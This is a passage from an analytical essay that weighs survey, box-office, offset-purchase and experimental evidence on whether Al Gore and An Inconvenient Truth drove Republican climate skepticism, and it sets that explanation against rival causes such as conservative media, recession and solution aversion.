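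This helps to explain Inhofe's absence from a channel so hostile to his opponents. Fox's hosts and commentators were making his case themselves, and a count of Republican politicians leaves them out. *Climate on Cable* (Feldman, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) found that Fox interviewed a higher ratio of doubters to believers than CNN or MSNBC did. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Climate Patterns*, the study found that 60 percent of Fox's airtime on global warming in 2007 and 2008 featured attacks on the mainstream scientific view, while 20 percent reflected it. Inhofe did appear on CNN, where Glenn Beck was then a host. On the day of the UN panel's report, Beck asked him whether it was fact or fiction, and Inhofe answered that it was all fiction.

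A Republican who became more skeptical in 2007 after watching a lot of Fox might have done so for different reasons. He might have heard Gore call for action and recoiled, which would be a messenger effect and a backlash. Or he might have heard Hannity, whom he trusted, call Gore a hypocrite and the science a fraud, and believed it. That would be persuasion by his own side, with Gore as the topic. The two could also work together, if years of ridicule made Gore's name enough to discredit anything attached to it. In every case the transcripts mention Gore often and Republican skepticism rises, so counting mentions can't separate the explanations. Merkley and Stecula (2020) tried to get closer to the cause with the later statistical tests and experiment in *Party Cues in the News*.

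The order of events gives some reason to favor the critics. Republican belief in warming held up in Pew's polls through 2006, when network coverage surged and was mostly sympathetic. It dropped between January 2007 and April 2008, as Fox increased its coverage and turned against Gore. If hearing Gore had been enough to make Republicans doubt warming, some of that drop should have come in 2006. The comparison is rough, because network coverage of Gore also peaked in 2007, and people may need to hear a politician many times before they associate an issue with him.

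Fox could also attack climate science without Gore. In late 2009, shortly before a UN summit in Copenhagen, someone published emails taken from climate researchers at a British university. Fox ran 1.7 hoax stories for every tragedy story that year, a higher ratio than in 2007, and by the summit its main targets were the scientists, the UN and the organizers. Perhaps the attacks would have been much the same if Gore had stayed out of public life. But Hannity still used him, telling viewers that since "Al Gore personifies the movement", nobody should be surprised that frauds were running it.

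## Who saw the film and what it changed in them

Most Americans who came across Gore in these years did so in the news, and far fewer watched the film. *An Inconvenient Truth* took $24,146,161 in American cinemas, according to *An Inconvenient Truth (2006)* in the box-office database The Numbers, and the average ticket that year cost $6.55. That works out to about 3.7 million tickets, or one for every 80 Americans. It sold more tickets than any other documentary in 2006, though *Deep Sea 3D*, about marine life, came close with 3.4 million, according to The Numbers' *Domestic Box Office Performance for Documentary Movies in 2006*.

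Many more people watched the film outside cinemas. The DVD came out in November 2006, and The Numbers estimates American disc sales at $33.5 million, or about 1.7 million copies if each sold for $20. In August 2007 the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy research group, asked 1,500 adults about the film for its *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll* (2007). Thirteen percent said they had seen it, 48 percent had only heard or read about it, and 38 percent had done neither. With roughly 225 million adults in the country, 13 percent is about 29 million people, or about eight times the number of cinema tickets. Rentals, borrowed discs and school screenings could explain much of the difference, though some respondents may have been remembering a trailer or a news clip.

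### How few Republicans watched

KFF published party breakdowns for many of its health questions but not for this one, so the evidence on viewers' politics is less exact. In an interview that the Breakthrough Institute quotes, Leiserowitz, who had studied the film's audience at Yale, said that viewers "tended to be liberal Democrats with higher education" and tended to be women. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet had expected such an audience, writing for Big Think that he found it hard to imagine anyone who already disliked Gore choosing to sit through a 90-minute slide lecture by him. Four in five Republicans did not view Gore favorably that summer.

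Republicans were also less likely to live near a cinema that showed it. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), Grant Jacobsen of the University of Oregon compared the distributor's list of the 1,389 zip codes where the film played with county votes in the 2004 presidential election. The correlation between an area's access to the film and its share of liberal votes was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

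The audience for *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's documentary attacking President Bush, is better documented and gives some idea of how lopsided such an audience can be. The film came out two years before Gore's and sold far more tickets. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Fahrenheit 9/11 Viewers and Limbaugh Listeners About Equal in Size* reports that so few Republicans in the University of Pennsylvania's election survey had seen it that the researchers could not measure their attitudes with confidence. Gore may have drawn a few more Republicans, since his film was mostly about ice and carbon dioxide and Moore's was meant to help defeat Bush.

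If a fifth of the 29 million people who said they had seen Gore's film were Republicans or leaned Republican, which is a generous assumption, that would be just under 6 million people. About 34 percent of the adults in KFF's poll were Republicans or leaners, which implies some 76 million nationally, so about 8 percent of them would have seen the film by August 2007. In Pew's polls, Republican belief in warming fell 13 points between January 2007 and April 2008. Republican viewers were too few to have caused a fall that large, even if every one of them had become a skeptic, and too few to have caused much of a rise. Any effect Gore had on Republican opinion must therefore have been mostly on people who never saw the film.

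Persuasion of viewers could explain more of the change among Democrats. If seven in ten viewers were Democrats or leaned that way, nearly a fifth of all Democrats had seen the film. If one in five of those viewers came to worry "a great deal" because of it, the share of Democrats who worried that much would have risen by almost 4 points. Gallup recorded a rise of 7 points between March 2006 and March 2007. One in five is a high estimate, since about half of Democrats already gave that answer before the film opened. But persuasion among viewers alone could plausibly have added a point or two to the partisan gap.

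### What watching did to people

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, ran two studies, one with moviegoers and one with students. In both, watching the film increased people's knowledge of global warming, their concern about it and their willingness to cut their own emissions. The moviegoers had chosen to see the film, so the student sample helps check whether it changes only people who would buy a ticket. But a follow-up a month later found that the greater willingness had not necessarily led to action, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on*.

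In a British experiment, Beattie and colleagues (2011, *An inconvenient truth?*) tested whether the film might instead discourage people. An earlier survey had found that better-informed people felt less responsible for global warming and less concerned about it, perhaps because the scale of the problem overwhelmed them. But the survey had measured knowledge and attitudes at the same time, so it could not show which caused which. The researchers played clips from the film to groups of participants and measured their mood and five attitudes: whether they accepted the message, wanted to act, felt able to act, shifted responsibility to others, and felt fatalistic. The clips made people less happy and less calm, but also more motivated to do something about climate change, more confident that they could, and less inclined to think that they had no control over it.

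The British result is good evidence that the film's content could motivate people, but poor evidence about Republicans, because even Britons who found Gore tiresome did not belong to a party he had run against. Much the same applies to Sweden, where Löfgren and Nordblom (2010), in *Attitudes towards CO2 taxation*, surveyed people in September and December 2006 and found that attitudes toward the carbon tax on gasoline had become much more positive. The film was released in Sweden between the two surveys, but the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, also came out then, so the surveys cannot separate their effects.

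Surveys of viewers also tend to have trouble measuring increases in concern, because many viewers are already very concerned before they see the film. For *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) recruited people in the foyer of an Edinburgh cinema at 21 screenings of *The Age of Stupid*, a British climate film set in a ruined 2055. Of the 241 who filled in questionnaires before and after, 82 percent were already "very concerned" about climate change beforehand, and 62 percent had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it. After the film 83 percent were very concerned, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Yet when Howell asked directly, 52 percent said that their concern had increased "a lot". They may have exaggerated because they liked the film, or their concern may have risen but the scale had no higher option to record it.

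If Gore's audience resembled that one, some of the film's effect would not show up in national polls. Nisbet suspected this at the time. He argued in Big Think's *Inconvenient Truth* that opinion had changed very little since the premiere, and that Americans who were already concerned now felt more strongly while many others went on ignoring the problem. Stronger feeling matters politically because people who have it donate and campaign, but a poll that counts how many people believe the planet is warming does not measure it.

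Howell also contacted her viewers again 10 to 14 weeks later, and 162 replied. Their gains in motivation and in the sense that they could do something had disappeared, although some had changed their behavior in the meantime. If the effect on Gore's viewers was also short-lived, a poll taken the following spring would have shown little of it.

### Carbon offsets near the cinemas

Jacobsen looked at purchases of carbon offsets instead of using questionnaires. An offset is a payment to a project, such as a wind farm or a new forest, that is supposed to cancel out some of the buyer's emissions. Carbonfund, a nonprofit seller, gave Jacobsen records of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008, with dates and zip codes. A typical offset covered a year and cost about $100.

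People who lived near a cinema showing the film were richer, better educated and more urban than people who did not, and they would have bought more offsets even without the film. Jacobsen therefore compared changes in purchases instead of levels. He measured how much purchases rose in June and July 2006, when the film made most of its money, in zip codes within 10 miles of one that showed it, and subtracted the rise over the same two months in zip codes farther away. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the film's effect if purchases in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They did follow nearly the same trend before the film arrived, and again a few months after it left.

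In those two months, purchases near the cinemas rose about 50 percent relative to purchases elsewhere. Other statistical models gave 45 and 63 percent. The increase was about 50 percent within 5 miles of a cinema zip code and 26 percent between 5 and 10 miles, though the 26 percent could be due to chance. Purchases did not dip afterwards, as they would have if the film had only led people to make planned purchases sooner.

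By October 2006 the effect was close to zero. The offsets that people had bought in June and July 2006 ran out after a year. If those buyers had renewed, purchases near the cinemas should have jumped again in the summer of 2007, but they didn't. Carbonfund emailed its customers often but didn't remind them that their year was up, so some may have forgotten to renew.

The 50 percent increase was also small in absolute terms. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets near the cinemas in those two months, and Jacobsen attributes 182 of them, worth $16,150, to the film. Scaling up to the whole industry, he estimates that the film led to 7,280 extra offsets nationally, or one for every 500 cinema tickets. These offsets covered about as much carbon dioxide as 5,500 American households produce in a year.

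Jacobsen checked whether the effect depended on local politics. He estimated that the effect on purchases was 3.5 percentage points larger for every 5 percentage points lower the liberal vote share was. If the film had put conservatives off, its effect should have been smaller in conservative places. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the people who saw the film in conservative counties may well have been liberals.

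Offset sales would be a poor measure of backlash against the film. Hardly anyone bought offsets in 2006, so a Republican whom Gore repelled would have bought none with or without the film.

### National concern and mentions of the film

Jacobsen suspected that the film had also changed public opinion, and cited Pew polls in which the share of Americans who blamed human activity for warming rose from 41 percent in June 2006 to 50 percent in July. That rise represents about 20 million adults. The film sold roughly 3 million tickets in those two months, so its viewers could have accounted for only a small part of the rise, even if all of them had changed their minds. The rest must have come from news coverage, something unrelated or chance. By August the figure had fallen to 47 percent.

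To test the effect of the wider publicity, researchers need to measure opinion far more often than once a year. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combines 74 surveys conducted between 2002 and 2010 into a quarterly index of national concern. Pollsters ask different questions at irregular times, and 40 percent on one question may represent more concern than 60 percent on another. The index therefore uses a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares each question only with earlier results for the same question. If 40 percent gave the worried answer in one quarter and 44 percent in a later one, that counts as a rise of a tenth, whatever the wording. The method then combines these changes across all the questions, giving more weight to the ones that tend to move together.

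They then tested whether the index rose and fell with extreme weather, scientific information, the amount of news coverage, and what politicians in Congress said and how they voted, among other factors. To measure advocacy, they counted climate stories in 12 environmental and 6 conservative magazines and the number of times the New York Times mentioned *An Inconvenient Truth*, according to Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). They used the newspaper's mentions as a proxy for overall media attention to the film.

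Concern was higher when the Times mentioned the film more, after controlling for the other factors. According to the passage Planetsave quotes from the article, if the two were unrelated, a link this strong would appear by chance at most once in a thousand tries. This is the strongest statistical evidence that the film raised concern across the country.

The small probability hides a weakness. The index covers 36 quarters, and the film did not exist for the first 16, so the Times cannot have mentioned it then. Mentions must have jumped in 2006, just as national concern was climbing. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007, then fell to 28 percent in 2010, according to Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*. A count of mentions would also reflect anything else unusual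 about 2006 and 2007 that the researchers had not measured, though they had measured several of the obvious candidates, including the weather and the economy. Editors also run more stories on a subject when readers are already worried about it, so public concern may have led to some of the mentions.

A statistically significant effect can still be small. In a passage that the Breakthrough Institute quotes, Brulle and colleagues concluded that mass communication efforts had only a minor influence on concern about climate change, and that division among political elites had a much larger one.

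The index is also an average, and an average can rise while the parties move apart. In a country with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, if concern rises by 20 points among Democrats and falls by 5 among Republicans, the national figure rises by 7.5 points and the partisan gap grows by 25. The national figure would rise by the same amount if concern rose by 7.5 points in both parties, but the gap would not change.

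In Gallup's polls from 2004 to 2007, worry rose in both parties but faster among Democrats, a result between these two cases. The index did not separate Republicans from Democrats, so it could not show this difference or support Brulle's later dismissal of the idea that Gore had contributed to partisanship on climate.

### Whether any study could have caught opposite reactions

A before-and-after study could detect the film persuading Democrats and repelling Republicans only if it recorded each viewer's party and included enough Republicans, who are especially hard to find in a cinema audience. If a tenth of Howell's 241 viewers had been Republicans or their equivalent, she would have had 24 of them, and chance alone could shift a percentage in a group that small by 20 points in either direction. Showing clips to students and volunteers avoids studying only people who chose to buy a ticket,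 but researchers still need to recruit enough Republicans and report their answers separately. The reported results from Nolan and from Beattie and colleagues are averages for everyone who watched.

Jacobsen came closest to testing for a backlash, and found no sign that the film had less effect in conservative areas. He compared places rather than individuals, though, and his measure was already so low that it could hardly fall. None of these four studies found Republicans becoming less concerned, but none had a good chance of detecting it, so they are weak evidence against a backlash and no evidence for one.

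The people most likely to have reacted against the film were the 48 percent of adults who had heard of it without seeing it. In the same August 2007 poll, KFF asked people in that position about another documentary, *Sicko*, Michael Moore's attack on American health insurance, which had opened nationally a little over a month before. Only 4 percent had seen it, but another 42 percent had heard or read about it. KFF asked both groups whether *Sicko*, or what they had heard of it, had changed their minds.

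Opinions of *Sicko* split by ideology. Among people who knew of the film, 43 percent of liberals and 9 percent of conservatives had a very positive impression, according to KFF's *Michael Moore's "Sicko"* (2007). But 43 percent of everyone who knew of it said it had made them more likely to think the health system needed reform, and only 2 percent said less likely. Even among Republicans, 23 percent said more likely. Moore was more provocative on whether other countries do better, and the response was less favorable, with 37 percent saying the film had made them more likely to think so and 10 percent less likely.

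This is mildly reassuring about partisan documentaries, since Moore was no more neutral a messenger than Gore, but it is weak evidence. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and a Republican who turned further against reform because Moore supported it would probably have told the interviewer that the film had made no difference. *Sicko* had also been out for only weeks, while Gore stayed in the news for years. KFF asked respondents whether they had seen or heard about *An Inconvenient Truth* too, but not whether it had changed their opinions.

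## Tests of whether Democratic messengers made Republicans more skeptical

Studies of the film's viewers could not show whether Gore repelled Republicans who only heard about him. Research on Democratic politicians in general comes closer to answering that question. It began nine years before the film, with a White House campaign that Gore took part in as vice president.

### The White House campaign of 1997

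On October 6, 1997, the Clinton administration held a televised conference on climate change to build public support for the treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. For the next two months, Clinton and Gore argued that warming was a real threat, while many prominent Republicans and conservatives questioned it and business groups paid for advertisements. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) compared two national surveys, one of 688 adults just before the conference and one of 725 different adults after the Kyoto meeting.

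The campaign drew news coverage. ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN ran 12 stories on global warming from July to September and 224 from October to December, and newspaper stories rose from 214 to 519. In the later period, 79 percent of the television stories included someone who said warming existed, and 8 percent included someone who doubted it. The share of Americans who had given the issue at least a moderate amount of thought rose from 54 to 65 percent.

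Yet average opinion hardly moved. The share of people who thought the world's temperature had probably been rising went from 77 percent before the campaign to 79 percent afterwards. Krosnick and his coauthors suspected that opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans had canceled out, so they looked separately at people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans. The last two questions in the table come from Krosnick and Visser's earlier report on the same surveys, *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming* (1998).

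Percentage giving each answer before and after the campaign, from Krosnick and colleagues and Krosnick and Visser:

| Answer | Strong Democrats, before | After | Strong Republicans, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73 | 87 | 68 | 69 |
| Warming will happen in the future | 75 | 77 | 66 | 55 |
| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88 | 94 | 84 | 80 |
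| Countries that get US aid should have to cut air pollution | 74 | 84 | 67 | 70 |
| Warming would be bad | 54 | 59 | 51 | 53 |
| Warming would cause none of six listed harms | 15 | 4 | 11 | 27 |

The gap widened on every question, but not always because Republicans became more skeptical. On whether warming had been happening, it grew by 13 points, all because strong Democrats became more convinced. On whether warming would happen in the future, it also grew by 13 points, 11 of them because strong Republicans became more skeptical. Strong Republicans' skepticism grew most clearly about consequences. The share of them who expected none of the six harms, which included rising seas and food shortages, more than doubled. But the share who thought warming would be bad rose slightly.

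The first survey included only 115 strong Democrats and 81 strong Republicans, and the second included 73 and 89. With groups of Republicans this small, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 15 points on the question about future warming, so the 11-point fall might not reflect a real change. The 16-point rise in those who expected no harms is too big to dismiss that way, but it is the most striking result from a long questionnaire, and long questionnaires usually produce one or two striking results by chance.

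The Democratic figures have a different problem, because strong Democrats made up 17 percent of the first sample and only 10 percent of the second. If the second sample was missing the less committed among them, the rest would have looked more convinced about warming even if nobody had changed their mind.

The campaign seems to have divided people who said they knew little about the issue more than people who said they knew a lot. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article by the same researchers in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank that sponsored the surveys, splits strong partisans by how much they said they knew. Among those who said they knew little or nothing, the partisan gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20. Among the rest, it grew from 9 to 11. In later polls, by contrast, the gaps were widest among educated and attentive people, and Guber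 concluded that people sort by party only as they learn about an issue and become familiar with cues from political elites.

The two findings may be compatible. Better-informed partisans already differed by 9 points before the conference, perhaps because they had picked up the party cues earlier, and the autumn's coverage was heavy enough to reach everyone else. But dividing the strong partisans again leaves only about 30 to 70 people in each group. On the foreign aid question, the gap grew by 25 points among people who knew little and shrank by 20 points among people who knew more. I would expect swings like that from such small samples.

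Clinton and Gore's opponents were also talking, and the public was evidently hearing them. The administration was arguing that scientists agreed about whether warming was happening, but the share of Americans who thought scientists disagreed a lot about this rose from 60 to 67 percent. A strong Republican who stopped expecting harm from warming may have reacted against Clinton, or may have believed the Republicans who disputed him. Krosnick and colleagues leaned toward the second explanation, describing people as "taking cues from elites they trusted". They also did not measure reactions to Gore separately from reactions to Clinton.

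Any divide was still mostly among strong partisans. In Gallup's poll that November, in the middle of the campaign, Democrats and Republicans as a whole differed by only 4 points on whether the effects of warming had begun.

### Democratic politicians in the news from 2001 to 2014

*Party Cues in the News* tests the backlash theory over a much longer period. Merkley and Stecula combined 172 poll questions into an index of climate skepticism, measured quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014. They examined skepticism among Republicans as well as the whole public. They then used a computer to search news stories about climate change, measuring the total number of stories, the percentage with cues from Democratic politicians, and the percentage with cues from Republican ones.

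To find out which came first, the cues or the skepticism, they used Granger tests, named after the economist Clive Granger. Such a test starts by predicting this quarter's skepticism from its own past. It then adds the past values of Democratic cues and checks whether the predictions improve by more than chance would allow. In its simplest form, with a delay of one quarter, the equation is:

S(t) = a + b × S(t−1) + c × D(t−1) + error

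Here S(t) is Republican skepticism this quarter, and D(t−1) is the Democratic share of climate stories last quarter. If c is reliably above zero, a larger Democratic share in one quarter is followed by more skepticism among Republicans in the next than we would predict from their earlier opinions.

Merkley and Stecula report in their Breakthrough Institute essay that Democratic cues appeared to precede Republican skepticism. This makes it less likely that Democrats were only responding to Republican doubts, but it doesn't prove that the cues caused the skepticism. When Congress takes up a climate bill, Democrats may speak for it early, and conservative groups may campaign against it as the vote approaches. Democratic cues would then predict Republican skepticism even if only the conservative campaign had changed anyone's mind.

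They also ran a regression. With the two estimates that matter most for Gore written in, it looks like this:

Republican skepticism = 0.03 × D − 0.004 × N + other factors + error

D is the percentage of climate stories with Democratic cues, and N is the number of climate stories in the quarter. Skepticism is measured in standard deviations; one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a quarter's index and the average over the whole period. A 10-point rise in the percentage of stories with Democratic cues goes with 0.3 standard deviations more skepticism among Republicans, and 100 more climate stories in a quarter go with 0.4 standard deviations less.

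The article's estimate for coverage is as important to a judgment of Gore as the "Republican Backlash" in its subtitle. Republicans were less skeptical when climate change got more news coverage, as long as the share of stories with Democrats in them did not rise. Brulle and colleagues had similarly found that concern among the public as a whole rose with the amount of coverage.

Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster (2017), in *The great divide*, covered the same years. They used 145 polls to build separate indexes of concern for Democrats and Republicans, then compared quarterly changes in each index with changes in the number of climate stories that particular outlets ran. Republican concern rose with coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC, and on CNN. It fell with coverage on the public broadcaster PBS, on two liberal comedy programs and on Rush Limbaugh's radio show. They suggest that Republicans may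 reconsider when they hear about climate change from a source they think is neutral, and hold more firmly to their views when they think the source is liberal.

The contrast between PBS and the commercial networks is fragile, although it would fit a messenger effect. The two estimates are the same size with opposite signs, 0.74 and −0.74. Estimates like these often appear when two measures move so closely together that a regression cannot reliably separate their effects. Together they explained 24 percent of the variation in Republican concern. If Carmichael and colleagues standardized their figures in the usual way, this implies a correlation of about 0.8 between coverage on PBS and coverage on the networks. In a typical quarter the two rose or fell together, so their estimated effects on Republicans would have mostly canceled.

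Carmichael and colleagues also found no detectable relation between Fox News coverage and Republican concern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Fox's attacks on Gore and climate scientists persuaded its viewers. More climate talk from Limbaugh was associated with more concern among Democrats, though presumably few Democrats were listening to him. The researchers counted stories without measuring their content, and with only 54 quarters of data they could not include every outlet and the state of the economy in one model.

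Merkley and Stecula's series is only slightly longer, at 56 quarters, and the quarters are not independent tests. The Democratic share of climate news rose most after 2008, and Republican belief in warming fell sharply between 2008 and 2010. One large episode like that can largely determine the result of a regression. There was also a recession, a new Democratic president and a fight over climate legislation in the same years. The annual series goes back further but has only 29 data points.

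### How a film could push in both directions

A film like Gore's would change both numbers in the regression, since it puts a Democrat in the news and also creates more news. As a hypothetical example, suppose a quarter would have had 400 climate stories, 100 of them with Democratic cues, and a new film adds 100 more stories. The effect on Republican skepticism depends on how many of the added stories feature Democrats.

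Illustrative change in Republican skepticism, in standard deviations:

| Added stories with Democratic cues | Democratic share of all stories (was 25%) | Change due to Democratic share | Change due to extra coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.55 |
| 50 | 30% | +0.15 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| 92 | 38.4% | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| All 100 | 40% | +0.45 | −0.40 | +0.05 |

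If 92 of the 100 new stories feature Democrats, the two effects cancel, and polls would show no change among Republicans. If only half do, Republicans become less skeptical even though a Democrat made the film. This could help explain why Republican worry and belief did not fall in Gallup's and Pew's polls while the film was in cinemas.

It also shows that whether the film made Republicans more skeptical depends on what it is compared with. A film that produced 100 stories full of Democrats would have made almost no difference compared with no film at all, but it would have left Republicans 0.6 standard deviations more skeptical than they would have been after a film that got the same coverage without any Democrats.

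A film without a famous politician might have got less coverage, though. If a little-known scientist had presented it and it had produced only 20 extra stories, none with Democrats, the model implies that skepticism would have fallen by about 0.12. Skepticism would then have been lower than if every story about Gore's film featured a Democrat, but higher than if only half of them did. Merkley and Stecula acknowledge in the Breakthrough Institute essay that there is often "a trade-off between salience and politicization", salience being the attention an issue gets.

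The arithmetic depends on the starting point. If the quarter had only 200 climate stories, 50 of them with Democratic cues, 100 new stories full of Democrats would raise the Democratic share from 25% to 50% and Republican skepticism by 0.35. The arithmetic also assumes that coverage and cues can vary separately, which they rarely do. Carmichael and Brulle, in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, found that coverage of climate change is largely a result of elite cues and the economy. Heavy coverage may also coincide with events that worry Republicans for other reasons, in which case the regression overstates the effect of the extra stories.

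### The 2019 experiment

An experiment avoids most of these difficulties because the researcher decides who sees which cue. In 2019 Merkley and Stecula recruited 2,970 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They divided the participants into six groups that differed in the political cues they saw, then measured each person's climate skepticism on a scale from 0 to 1.

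A cue from Democratic politicians endorsing climate science raised skepticism among strong Republicans by 0.06. On a question with five answers evenly spaced from 0 to 1, that would be about one in four strong Republicans moving one step toward doubt. The effect was modest, but it came from a single exposure and went in the direction the backlash theory predicts.

A hostile cue from Republican politicians also raised skepticism among strong Republicans by 0.06, and the two cues together raised it by 0.09. So once strong Republicans had heard their own side attack climate science, hearing Democrats defend it added only about 0.03. Fox viewers in 2007 were already hearing plenty of attacks, so the smaller figure may be a better estimate of Gore's effect on them. But differences this small are uncertain, and the experiment cannot show whether the effects would grow or fade over years of repetition.

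A cue that signaled consensus did not drive the parties apart. This is hard to explain if Republicans were simply annoyed at hearing about climate change again, but it fits Zaller's theory that public opinion divides when elites visibly divide.

In Merkley and Stecula's experiment, a Republican cue had as much effect as a Democratic one. That is hard to reconcile with their claim in the Breakthrough Institute essay that the most likely explanation for Republicans' climate denial is clear signals from Democratic elites, "not Republicans". Their case for putting more weight on Democrats must therefore rest on how often the public heard from each party. By their count, Democrats at times appeared in more than half of climate stories, while Republicans' share had fallen below a tenth by the end of the period. But that count leaves out talk-show hosts, and *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About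 Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) argues that conservatives did listen to their own side.

The participants were people who do paid tasks online, not a random sample of the country. Such people tend to be younger and more liberal than other Americans, and the strong Republicans among them may not resemble the retired Fox viewers who heard about Gore most nights. By 2019 nearly everyone who followed politics knew where the Democrats stood on climate, so participants may have learned little from the cue, and the same cue could have had more effect in 2006. But the parties also disliked each other more in 2019, which could have made the reaction stronger.

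### From Democrats in general to Gore

The regression and the experiment both test Democratic politicians as a group. The essay applies the results to Gore because he was heavily covered and unpopular with Republicans. This inference is reasonable, but the timing weakens it. The essay dates the sustained rise in Democratic cues to 2006, when the film came out. In the underlying article, their share rises most after 2008, when Obama was president and Democrats in Congress were trying to pass a climate bill. Gore's fame peaked in 2006 and 2007, so the regression result may be due more to Obama than to Gore.

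The regression gives a rough upper limit on how much Gore raised Republican skepticism. In 2007 he appeared in 17 percent of climate stories in the largest newspapers and 23 percent on network television. Suppose that if he had stayed out of public life, there would have been just as many stories, but none of those he appeared in would have included any Democrat. At 0.03 standard deviations per percentage point, his presence would then have raised Republican skepticism by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Neither assumption is realistic, because other Democrats would have appeared in some of those stories and some would never have run. If Gore was responsible for 150 extra stories a quarter, the effect of the added coverage alone would have lowered skepticism by 0.6 standard deviations.

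Gore could also have repelled Republicans more than an ordinary Democrat did. Nicholson's experiment suggests this, since leaders' names repelled voters and party labels did not. Researchers could measure the difference for Gore by showing one group of Republicans a statement from him and another group the same statement from a little-known Democrat. If skepticism scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and Gore's name raises them by 0.03 more than the other Democrat's does, a reliable test would need about 1,600 strong Republicans in each group. Merkley and Stecula had about 495 people in each group, counting all parties.

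Some Republicans may react against the message no matter who delivers it. Carmichael and colleagues describe an experiment by the political scientist Jack Zhou, published in 2016, in which Republicans who read arguments for paying more attention to climate change became more skeptical and less supportive of action. If the argument alone puts people off, replacing Gore would have helped less than his critics assume.

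In *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, a reply to Merkley and Stecula published by the Breakthrough Institute, George Marshall, founder of the British charity Climate Outreach, disputed the emphasis on party cues. He argued that attitudes grow out of innate biases, life experience and worldview, and that group identity then amplifies them. Merkley and Stecula's experiment is a partial answer, because random assignment should spread worldviews and experience evenly across the conditions, and the cues still made a difference. But the effect was only 0.06, so other factors could account for much of the skepticism that strong Republicans had before they saw any cue.

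## Other causes of the divide and how much they leave for Gore

Democratic messengers may have put some Republicans off, but a lot else was changing in the same years, and scholars have proposed at least five other causes of the growing partisan gap. Each implies something about when Republicans should have become less concerned about climate change, and most of these predictions can be checked against Gallup and Pew polls.

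### Five rival explanations and their timing

The best-known other cause of the divide is organized denial, the campaign by industry groups and conservative think tanks against climate research. If it changed minds through the news, Republican doubt should have grown as the public met more of its arguments. The early timing fits, since the campaign was under way in the 1990s and Republican belief was slipping by 2003, but the later trend doesn't. In their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula report that close to 45 percent of climate coverage stressed scientific uncertainty during the 1997 Kyoto debate, when the parties differed least, and only about 10 percent did by 2014. The campaign could still have worked through politicians and talk-show hosts. Dunlap and colleagues, who hold the conservative movement chiefly responsible for denial, also describe an experiment in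 which a denial message lowered people's belief in climate change, while hopeful ways of presenting the issue had no effect.

If conservative media were the cause, belief should have dropped among their regular audience once the hosts turned hostile. That fits 2007, when Fox turned against Gore and Republican belief fell in Pew's polls. The Green New Deal, a set of climate policies that Democrats promoted from late 2018, later followed a similar pattern. Rode and Ditto (2021) note that conservatives supported it at first and then opposed it, especially those who used conservative media, while liberals' support grew. But people choose their channels, so conservative media could make viewers doubt climate change, or people who already doubt it could choose conservative media.

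Republican leaders took a harder line after Barack Obama's election in November 2008. According to Dunlap and colleagues, they met over dinner on the night of his inauguration to plan how to undermine his administration, and in 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, took up climate denial. Most of the big fall that Gallup recorded among Republican voters came too early to be explained by this. The share who said that the effects of warming had begun dropped from 42 percent in March 2008 to 32 percent in March 2009, before the Tea Party's spring and summer protests, and then only to 29 percent by March 2010. The leaders' harder line better explains why the Republican share was so slow to recover. By 2015 it was 34 percent, while the Democratic share was 75 percent, one point below its 2008 level.

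A recession should make warming seem less urgent to everyone. Between March 2008 and March 2009 the Democratic share fell by 8 points and the Republican share by 10, which looks more like a shared shock than a reaction to one party's spokesman. Carmichael and colleagues found that Republican concern dropped when unemployment rose, and that economic conditions and war deaths together explained more of the movement in it than any group of media outlets they tested. But the financial crash came in autumn 2008, after Pew had recorded its 13-point fall in Republican belief. A recession that ended in 2009 also cannot explain why Gallup's gap was as wide in 2015 as in 2010.

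The remaining explanation is that Republicans disliked the proposed policies. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay used the term "solution aversion" for people's tendency to doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the remedy. In one of their experiments, Republicans were more willing to believe a forecast of warming when it came with a free-market remedy than when it came with government regulation. Dan Kahan and colleagues found a similar effect with news articles, according to the Breakthrough Institute. People who had first read about carbon regulation were more divided over climate science than people who had read something unrelated, while those who had read about nuclear power or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) were less divided. The Niskanen Center describes an experiment by Graham Dixon of Ohio State University in which free-market ideas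 reduced conservatives' skepticism.

None of these effects requires a disliked politician. Gore had advocated carbon taxes since the early 1990s, so some of the hostility that looks like a reaction to him may have been a reaction to the taxes. But solution aversion does not easily explain why the partisan gap in Gallup's polls grew from 4 points in 1997 to 41 in 2010, since the main proposed remedies were taxes and limits on emissions throughout that period.

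### Attentive conservatives

The political scientist Michael Tesler tested whether conservatives doubt global warming because of their general outlook or because of what political elites tell them. He compared their views on climate change with their views on evolution, where many conservatives also reject the scientific consensus. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following the news should make little difference to either. Tesler found that conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Graphs he supplied for The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) had already shown that better-educated liberals and conservatives were further apart on warming than less educated ones.

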